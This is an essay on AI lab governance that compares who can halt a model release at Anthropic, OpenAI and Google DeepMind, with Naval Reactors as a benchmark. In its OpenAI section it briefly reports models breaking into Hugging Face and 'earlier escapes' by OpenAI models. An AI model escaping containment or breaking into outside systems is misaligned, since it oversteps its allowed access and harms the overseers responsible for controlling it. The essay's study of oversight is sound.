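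According to Mowshowitz, the LTBT hadn't requested a review of the August 2026 report when it came out. METR, an outside organisation that tests advanced AI models, later reviewed one section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, nearly three months after the report. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. A review like this can correct the record or influence the next decision, but it comes too late to affect a launch in August.

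The LTBT's greatest power is its general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, which comes from the share registration document rather than the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the trustees thought the chief executive was ignoring the RSO, they could replace those directors with people who would intervene. This would take longer than a veto, and the trustees would have to be willing to change the board over a safety dispute.

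The trustees are well placed to disagree with management. They are independent of the company's managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) noted when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, in July. But Bernanke is an economist, and a trustee with his background would probably need an expert's help to judge whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons were good enough. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

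The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the LTBT and receives a quarterly report on possible breaches. It isn't fully separate from management, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

### Complaints about the RSO

Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the complaint, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, the options must include at least one board member.

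Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, record its findings and protect the person who complained from retaliation. If it finds a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated complaints policy that added channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The same route could help the RSO if the chief executive ignored a refusal and Anthropic released the model anyway. Any employee could report the release as a breach, and the board would hear of the complaint by the next quarterly update. However, the policy doesn't suspend a release during the investigation. It also has no special route for complaints about the chief executive, although it requires one for complaints about the RSO.

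### Decisions on record

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. They include filters that check conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and measures to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2.

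Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that they made little difference to the risks in question. That may well be right, but under the current policy the RSO approves models under rules that the RSO helps propose.

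The February 2026 Risk Report found low risk in all four categories it examined and concluded that the benefits of Anthropic's work justified continuing. Because the risks were so low, the company didn't need a marginal risk argument, so the board and the LTBT didn't have to approve the report. Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO should have approved the conclusion, but it uses "we" and names nobody, so readers can't tell whether either of them had doubts.

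There is more evidence of disagreement over the August report. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had downgraded its February verdict, and that people inside the company had disagreed about raising the risk rating. The filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. An RSO can refuse a plan with weak safeguards, but the episode shows that any approval right is limited to faults someone has noticed. Naval Reactors reduces this problem by keeping its own staff in the shipyards and requiring regular letters from captains.

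The August report also revealed an unreleased Anthropic model, Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz wrote that the company planned to keep Model 2 for its own use, and suggested that it might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors. Withholding it would be a safety refusal only if the reason was danger, and neither account identifies who made the decision.

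On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress, and the company had earlier told investors that it might soon reach this point. It based the determination on what it expected from future models. A day before the announcement, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed the threshold by itself.

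The two statements are compatible, but they leave the RSO to interpret whether only future models count as crossing the threshold. A model that crosses it is "highly capable", and any heavily redacted report on such a model must have an outside review. If only future models count, that duty may not apply yet. Zinner reported that METR put the speed-up implied by the private August report at 1.97 times, just below the doubling that the policy requires. As Zinner describes it, the filing does not identify who made the determination.

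The named spokesman for the pause on new advanced models at the end of November was the chief executive, Dario Amodei, not the RSO. Kaplan or a successor may have pressed for the pause, or for any of the earlier decisions. None of these accounts describes an RSO refusing a release that the chief executive wanted, so the view that the RSO holds a veto remains untested in public.

### The test case at Anthropic

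In the test case, the RSO has good grounds for refusing to approve the launch. The policy covers biological weapons, and the RSO has a written duty to approve deployment decisions. Anthropic also promises to keep its filters for this risk at least as strong as the early versions. If the new model's filters are weaker than those, the RSO can cite that commitment. If they are equally strong but the model is more dangerous, the RSO has to rely on judgement, and the chief executive can answer that no filter stops every determined user.

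On the veto reading, the model can't be released while the RSO refuses. The chief executive couldn't easily change the rule, because the policy requires the chief executive and the RSO to propose changes together. On the other reading, the chief executive can release the model on schedule and send the RSO's objections to the board and the LTBT if they form part of a Risk Report.

The chief executive might argue that rival models already give the same help. If this argument plays a major role in a Risk Report that the company is about to approve, the board and the LTBT must approve the report too. That would probably delay the launch and give the RSO two more groups to persuade. If no report is due, the RSO would have to argue that the same rule should apply to a single launch.

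If the RSO refuses to give way, the model will probably miss its release date. To release it anyway, the chief executive would have to act against the most natural reading of the company's policy. Staff could report the release as a breach, and the board would learn of it. A chief executive acting in good faith might well prefer to spend a few weeks improving the filters.

The policy sets no deadline for the RSO to agree, so a disagreement can continue for weeks. By the tenth week, a chief executive who is still unpersuaded has had plenty of time to find another RSO. In the naval case, the admirals would need two secretaries to remove the director and the president to approve a permanent successor. At Anthropic, the chief executive might need only to announce the change, unless the board or the LTBT stepped in.

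## Who at OpenAI can stop a release?

Inside OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only make recommendations. But the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can halt a release that the chief executive wants. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the SSC would keep this power. The SAG's role has no such protection because it comes from a policy that OpenAI can change on its own.

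| Step | Who acts | What an objection does |
|---|---|---|
| Review of test results and safeguards | SAG | Goes to the chief executive as a recommendation |
| Decision to release | Chief executive or a delegate | Keeps the model unreleased |
| Oversight of the decision | SSC | Can require more safeguards or halt the release |
| Reversal | Board of directors | Can reverse the decision or order a different course |

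### What the SAG reviews

The SAG works under the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would not cover a chatbot that gave some users dangerous dieting advice.

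Each area has two danger levels. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing danger much worse, for example by giving a novice real help in producing a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a weapon with no precedent. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

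The review starts with automated tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, and the SAG judges whether the model has reached either level. If the evidence is unclear, the SAG can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. For a model that needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

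The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend changes, such as limiting the initial release to trusted customers. The framework doesn't include outright refusal among these options, and the SAG is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The framework does let the SAG settle some questions. The SAG has the final say when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model. It also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. These rights affect which models get a full review and what the reviewers look for, but they don't let the SAG decide whether a model is released.

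### How the chief executive can decide without the SAG

Appendix B of the framework gives "all final decisions" to OpenAI's leadership, which it defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Those decisions include whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The appendix doesn't restrict whom the chief executive can designate, so it could be the executive in charge of the product.

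Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. According to the appendix, the SAG can't "filibuster". Its members therefore can't hold up a launch by withholding their recommendation or asking for another round of tests.

The SAG has less than an ordinary advisory right, because the chief executive can decide without hearing from it. It probably gives its view on most important models, since the framework assigns it a review of each one, but it can't insist on doing so.

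One argument for this arrangement is that a chief executive who decides alone can't blame a committee for the release of a dangerous model. An advisory group that could delay a launch indefinitely would effectively have a veto, and nobody would clearly be responsible for using it. Hyman Rickover similarly argued for having one responsible person at Naval Reactors, although there that person was in charge of safety.

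OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair to one-year terms and can reappoint the members. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. A chief executive who wants to remove a stubborn member can let the term expire instead of dismissing them. The Naval Reactors director has an eight-year term, and so can stay in office much longer despite being unpopular.

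OpenAI's promise not to release a High model without adequate safeguards applies to the chief executive, who also decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If the SAG thinks they aren't and the chief executive thinks they are, OpenAI can release the model without openly breaking its promise.

The framework also allows a marginal risk argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework doesn't require the board to approve a decision that relies heavily on such an argument.

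OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can report suspected breaches and can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but the framework doesn't require it to publish the SAG's recommendation. A chief executive could therefore reject the SAG's advice without outsiders learning of it.

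The SAG also depends on other staff for its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If such a team were disbanded, the SAG could keep its formal role but receive worse information.

### Has OpenAI changed these rules?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

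The update was already late by the framework's timetable. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical and promised to review it at least once a year.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in the autumn. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework" for the safety arguments it wants before large training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, including a revised Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November the company added *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains safeguards such as isolated test environments and monitoring.

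OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, refers readers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs deployment, so that appendix probably still applies to releases.

### How the SSC got the power to delay

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee had little independence from the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) reported in May that he would sit on it with board chair Bret Taylor and directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board.

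In September 2024, Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, who stayed on, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to Fortune (2024), the committee had previously made recommendations, but now it would supervise safety evaluations and could delay launches until the company addressed the committee's concerns.

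OpenAI's announcement, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), was less clear about who held the new power. It said that the SSC would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have the authority to delay them. This could mean that the committee can delay a launch alone, or that it needs the other directors to agree.

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 seemed to support the second reading. It lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, but gives the board the power to reverse those decisions. Six months later, OpenAI made a firmer promise about the committee itself.

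### The promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial business that the nonprofit oversaw. In 2024 it planned to restructure to raise money more easily. The first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, examined the plan.

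OpenAI changed course and kept the nonprofit in control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. In late October 2025 both states agreed not to object, and OpenAI made safety commitments in return.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards and can go as far as stopping a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

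The SSC can therefore hold back a new model even if it scores below the High level in all three areas of the Preparedness Framework. The SAG would have little reason to object to such a model, and the chief executive could fairly point out that it had passed. But the SSC wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a rule or misread a test.

The SSC also considers a wider range of issues than the SAG. Kolter told the Associated Press that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on people's mental health (O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval concerns catastrophic risks, would have no clear grounds under the company's policy to hold back a model because of its effects on mental health.

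### The "effective approval right"

The memorandum also provides for the SSC to have "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit and the corporation had to establish this right in a contract between them. The word "effective" suggests that the corporation needs the committee's agreement in practice, even if the contract uses some other legal mechanism to require it.

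An approval right would be stronger than the power to halt a release, because a model couldn't be released until the committee had approved it. The SSC had four members in November 2025. If they had split evenly on a release, the committee wouldn't have approved it, but it might not have halted it either.

It isn't clear which releases need approval. The memorandum applies the right to safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. A plan to weaken the filters against biological weapons would surely be covered. A routine launch under existing safeguards might not be, because the committee may already have approved those safeguards.

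The contract would probably answer this, but OpenAI hasn't published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to release the relevant wording and the nonprofit board's written resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority. California's attorney general is entitled to the contract and to any important amendments, so the state can check the unpublished terms.

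### A duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule covers decisions by the SSC's members. A director may not, for example, argue for releasing an unsafe model because a delay would hurt the share price.

The rule excludes some motives but leaves a lot of room for judgement. A director could argue in good faith that a new model will speed up medical research, that humanity benefits from having it sooner and that the remaining risk is worth taking. The rule permits this argument because it is about the mission. The directors must also recognise when a decision is about safety, and OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety decision.

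The SSC's chair has to be a director of the nonprofit who doesn't sit on the corporation's board. The chair can still attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety. As chair, Kolter can therefore hear the commercial case for a launch without having the duties of a director of the corporation.

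These rights also reduce the risk that the company will bypass the SSC, because the committee's chair can attend when the corporation's board discusses an upcoming model. But managers could still launch a model without the chair knowing if they never bring it to the board. Naval Reactors has its own people in the shipyards, whereas the SSC's chair relies largely on what the company tells its directors.

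### Who could overrule or replace the SSC?

The memorandum doesn't give the chief executive or the corporation's board any right to reverse a decision by the SSC. If the board had that right, the contract would have little effect.

The nonprofit's full board is a more likely route, since it gave the SSC its authority in 2024 and could presumably vote to change it. OpenAI would have to tell California's attorney general before any material change, so the directors couldn't quietly remove the power in the week of a launch.

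The board might find it easier to replace the committee's members than to change the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no fixed term for members and no special grounds for removing them. It names Kolter as chair only as of the date the restructuring took effect, so under its terms the board could choose another chair without formally changing the committee's authority.

Kolter does have one accidental protection against being replaced as chair. In September 2026 he was the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board, according to Not For Private Gain. To replace him, the board would have had to recruit a new director or persuade an existing one to leave the corporation's board.

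### How the states can enforce the agreements

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI released a model that the SSC had halted, the attorney general could ask the court to enforce the agreement. The memorandum doesn't set a fine or list the orders a judge might make. Its terms apply only to the two parties, so a customer or employee probably couldn't sue under it and would have to persuade the state to act.

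OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum alone, because termination requires both sides' written consent. The SSC is therefore better protected than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose role depends on a company policy, but less protected than the Naval Reactors director, whose powers last until Congress changes the law. A future California attorney general could agree to end the memorandum without a legislative vote.

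The state also reserved all its rights, and its decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given it accurate information. If OpenAI had misled the state about the committee, the attorney general could try to reopen the question of the restructuring. That is a serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size, though perhaps too drastic for a dispute over one model.

The attorney general's office might learn only after a model's release that OpenAI had ignored a refusal by the SSC. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet the office every quarter, but OpenAI doesn't have to report each refusal. The agreements are therefore better suited to preventing a gradual weakening of the committee than to stopping a particular launch.

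### The delays Kolter described

When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He said the new agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a rival AI company, had sued over OpenAI's move towards a conventional for-profit structure.

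Not For Private Gain quotes a longer passage from the trial transcript, in which Kolter added that the SSC had "many other times" asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

This is much better evidence than a policy document because it shows that the committee has intervened and the company has waited. The term "final review" also suggests that the SSC examines at least some models shortly before release, as an approval right would require.

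The informal delays may matter as much as the two formal ones. A committee entitled to information before it finishes a review can delay a launch just by asking a hard question. The SAG can ask the same question, but the chief executive can launch without waiting for the answer.

Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or the problems that caused them. He spoke of requests, which may have meant orders or may have meant that the company could decline. Because nobody pushed back, the two delays don't show what would happen if a chief executive refused. Management may already have had doubts and welcomed a reason to wait.

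Even Not For Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI on many other points, counts the company as keeping its promise that the Safety and Security Committee can halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony. There is no comparable public evidence for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Part-time members and a shared board

The critics mainly worry that the committee lacks the time and staff to use its power well. All its members are part-time directors. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs Quora. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only that March, and those it announced were mostly for making grants.

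Without enough staff, four busy committee members can read a summary and ask good questions, but they are unlikely to find a fault that the summary leaves out. The campaign also noted that nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI told the SSC about earlier escapes by its models before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of that incident.

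Taylor came closest to giving OpenAI's answer at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on the corporation's safety teams (Lopatto and Field, 2026). On this view, the committee doesn't need experts of its own because it can question the company's experts.

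The answer is reasonable up to a point, because a small separate staff would struggle to repeat the work of 200 specialists, and OpenAI has promised the SSC regular contact with those teams. But the specialists work for the company whose launches the committee has to judge. The experts at Naval Reactors also belong to the organisation that builds the product, but they report to the director, who can refuse to approve the product, while OpenAI's safety teams report to management rather than to Kolter.

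The agreements require the corporation to provide, free of charge, the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The SSC could therefore ask for a few full-time analysts, and the board could insist on them.

That depends on whether the nonprofit's board is willing to press the company. In September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, including Altman, and nine of them also sat on the corporation's board. When the agreements took effect, every member of the SSC except Kolter sat on the corporation's board too. A committee member who halts a launch may then have to discuss the lost revenue with the same colleagues.

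Six of the ten directors also had commercial links to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. One is D'Angelo, whose company's Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. His company sells access to OpenAI's models, so it has an interest in when new ones come out, though this doesn't show that he has ever judged a model too leniently.

In OpenAI's defence, the rule about the mission applies to both boards, so a director who sits on both should have the same duty on each when a safety question comes up. These directors must also take yearly training in their duties, although the corporation's compliance chief helps provide it.

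To reduce the overlap, the agreements also required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. By September 2026 OpenAI hadn't named one, and the deadline was in late October. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July, but they joined both boards, and both run companies that buy from OpenAI. A second nonprofit-only director would give Kolter an ally with no seat on the corporation's board, but a large majority of directors would still sit on both.

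Soon after the agreements, O'Brien quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, who was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff, but thought the commitments might have no practical effect. Calvin later co-signed the critical report by Not For Private Gain. He isn't a neutral observer, because OpenAI had subpoenaed him during the Musk lawsuit, but the group's lack of known staff is the problem he raised at the start.

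### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board used a stronger power than stopping a release when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned five days later, after employees protested (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Ilya Sutskever, a director who took part in the dismissal, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year.

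The board had the formal right to do this. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits who testified at the trial, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a board's job, and that dismissal is appropriate if the board finds the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. He clarified in court that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, according to California Insider. The directors still had their legal power, and they used it to reverse their own decision.

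When Rickover left, the programme carried on, and the Navy didn't need his engineers' consent to replace him. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, found they couldn't easily run the company without the people who wanted Altman back.

The events of 2023 don't imply that the SSC would lose a dispute over a single release. Employees would find a delayed model much easier to accept than the loss of a chief executive. Nobody loses a job, and a launch can stay on hold without the enthusiastic help of the whole staff. Some employees would probably welcome the delay.

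The attorneys general are more relevant if the chief executive defies the committee. Inside OpenAI, the nonprofit's last resort would be to replace the corporation's directors with people prepared to dismiss the chief executive. A similar attempt failed in 2023. Since then, the agreements with the two states have allowed the nonprofit to turn to an attorney general, who doesn't depend on the loyalty of OpenAI's staff.

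### The test case at OpenAI

In the test case, a patient user can persuade the new model to help with a biological weapon. If the model can give a novice meaningful help, it has reached the High level, and OpenAI has promised to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. The SAG reads the Safeguards Report, finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends changes, perhaps stronger filters or a release limited to approved laboratories.

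The chief executive disagrees, concludes that the safeguards are good enough, accepts the remaining risk and keeps the release date. Under Appendix B, that decision is final at this level. The chief executive can make it even if the SAG asks for more tests, so the SAG cannot delay the release on its own.

The outcome then depends on whether the SSC takes up the dispute. OpenAI's leadership is supposed to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and because everyone in the test case acts in good faith, the briefing includes the SAG's objection. The committee's members must decide within days whether to trust the SAG's judgement or the chief executive's. They have no staff of their own, so they may want to question the people who ran the tests, which could be enough to make the company miss its release date.

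If the SSC agrees with the SAG, it can halt the release. It can also require particular safeguards instead of leaving the choice of fix to the chief executive. The chief executive can try to persuade the members but has no stated right to overrule them, and they may not consider lost revenue. If the committee sides with the chief executive, the SAG can do nothing further.

The SSC's refusal doesn't expire. If it lasted for weeks, the pressure would come from the rest of the board. A majority of the nonprofit's directors could replace members of the committee, or narrow the committee's powers after giving California notice. Most of those directors also sit on the board of the company waiting to sell the model. They would have to justify the change by the mission alone, and the attorney general would have had time to ask questions.

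Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would have one vote among the directors in a decision to replace committee members. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive might be able to simply appoint a different Responsible Scaling Officer. The Navy Secretary and the Energy Secretary would both have to agree to end the Naval Reactors director's term early. OpenAI's committee falls between these two cases because its members' fellow directors could replace them.

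## What do Google DeepMind's safety councils decide?

Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches a defined level of danger can't be released to the public until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The rules don't name that body. The laboratory has two safety councils that review models and give advice, and a separate forum that "approves" releases. In its descriptions of these groups, Google doesn't say what happens when one of them objects.

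### Five bodies and what they do

| Body | Who leads it | What it considers | Google's wording | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice-president for responsibility | Research, projects and partnerships; safety results during development and before release | "evaluates", "advising", "informs release decisions" | Advisory, on the recent wording |
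| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Extreme risks from future AGI | "works closely with the RSC"; approved some safety plans under the 2025 rules | Unclear |
| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Not stated | Safety plans for models nearing a danger level, under the 2025 rules | "reviewed and approved" | Unclear |
| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Releases of new models | "approves model releases" | Approval |
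| AGI Futures Council | Not stated | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | "provides perspectives and recommendations" | Advisory |

The RSC is the best documented of the five. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of a model's new capabilities during development and gives the developers feedback. It can therefore object while they still have time to change the model. After training, staff run more tests to inform release decisions, and the council reviews those results too.

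The council's members seem to depend on the people who design the tests. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes how they met before the first Gemini model's release to learn how to interpret the results they would receive. This preparation was sensible, but members who need a briefing to interpret the results may struggle to notice that a test is missing.

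It's less clear whether the RSC makes release decisions or only advises on them. The paper on Google's image generator, *Imagen 3* (August 2024), described the council as reviewing a model's performance "to make release decisions". In the Gemini report of July 2025, the council only "informs" those decisions. Google may have moved the final decision elsewhere, or two groups of engineers may have described the same council differently. The earlier phrase is also ambiguous, because the council could have been reviewing results so that someone else could decide.

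The wording about the Launch Review forum is the strongest, and suggests that a model can't be released without the forum's agreement. But Google's *Progress Report* of February 2026 doesn't give the forum's members, chair or voting rules, so it's unclear whether the forum can check the laboratory's managers. It can if safety staff have a vote that managers can't override, but if the chief executive runs the forum, its approval is simply the chief executive's decision.

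### An approval right without a named holder

The *Frontier Safety Framework* is Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks and the closest equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 and still listed it as the newest version in July. This version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

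For each of these areas, the framework sets at least one Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. For weapons, a model reaches that level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to raise expected harm to a severe scale. The April version added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be significant but not severe. So far, this lower level applies to weapons and to models that might evade human control.

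Before a new model's first release outside Google, staff test it against these levels. If the model reaches none of them, the risk counts as acceptable under the framework, which requires no further approval. If it reaches one, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

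The model can then be released only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees that the remaining risk is acceptable. As worded, this gives the unnamed body an approval right, so the model stays unreleased if the body does nothing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have this right.

However, the right depends on someone first concluding that the model has reached a level, and the framework doesn't assign that judgement to the governance function. For an updated version of an existing model, staff repeat the full assessment only if they find meaningful new capabilities and believe these could undermine the earlier case for release. An overconfident tester could therefore keep a dangerous model from reaching the reviewers without breaking a rule.

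For misuse risks such as weapons, the approval covers only releases outside Google. For risks from automated AI research and loss of control, it also covers some high-risk uses inside the company.

The body can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It can also accept a marginal risk argument. The framework doesn't require board approval for heavy reliance on such an argument, as Anthropic's policy does, or a public announcement, as OpenAI's does.

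### What the 2025 version said about the councils

The framework used to be more specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) required staff to prepare a response plan when tests gave early warning that a model was nearing a critical level. Corporate governance bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council had to review and approve the plan. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically checking how the company carried out the framework.

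Even then, the wording let Google choose who approved a plan. One council could do it without the others, and "such as" allowed for a body that wasn't on the list. But an outsider at least knew which groups were likely to be involved. The plan could also put release or further development "on hold" until the company had adequate safeguards.

Version 3.1 omits the councils' names and the sentence about a hold. It still provides for response plans but doesn't require anyone to approve them. Its new governance section is one short paragraph that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" and mentions "escalation procedures" without explaining who is responsible or where a dispute goes. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called this section "thin" and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

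Google may have removed the names simply to avoid rewriting the policy each time it reorganises its committees, as large companies often do. But with the general phrase, Google could also move the approval from a safety council to a group of product managers without changing the published text.

The newer text is stronger in one respect: it covers more releases. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before "general availability". The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), applied its review to external deployments generally, and version 3.1 keeps that scope. The company can no longer avoid the review just by calling a public release a trial. For small private releases, however, version 3.1 lets staff skip the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

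### A laboratory inside Alphabet

Unlike the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who head their companies, Google DeepMind's chief executive runs a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a public company. Google's chief executive could therefore reverse a release decision, and Alphabet's board could press for a reversal or replace the managers involved. The framework neither grants nor restricts these powers, so ordinary company authority applies.

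With that authority, Google's leaders could hold back a model that the laboratory had cleared, or insist on releasing one that a safety council had opposed. Google separately reviews many of the products built on its models, through expert risk reviews and other launch forums. A refusal there might keep a model out of one product without affecting developers who use the model directly.

The AGI Futures Council is the only one of the five bodies with a stated place for Alphabet's directors, some of whom may be independent of management. It deals with long-term questions, such as how to spread the benefits of AGI. It can only make recommendations and has no stated role in individual launches.

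Outsiders can test the models but have no vote on their release. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3, and independent evaluators such as Apollo Research also assessed it. Under its framework, Google aims to share information with the authorities, where that would help, if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with. These arrangements don't let an outsider go to court over a release, as California's attorney general can with OpenAI.

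When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it didn't make the board's membership public. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. That structure might have given DeepMind's leaders some legal protection against an order from Google. Without it, their authority over releases depends on what Google allows.

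### Two restricted launches in 2026

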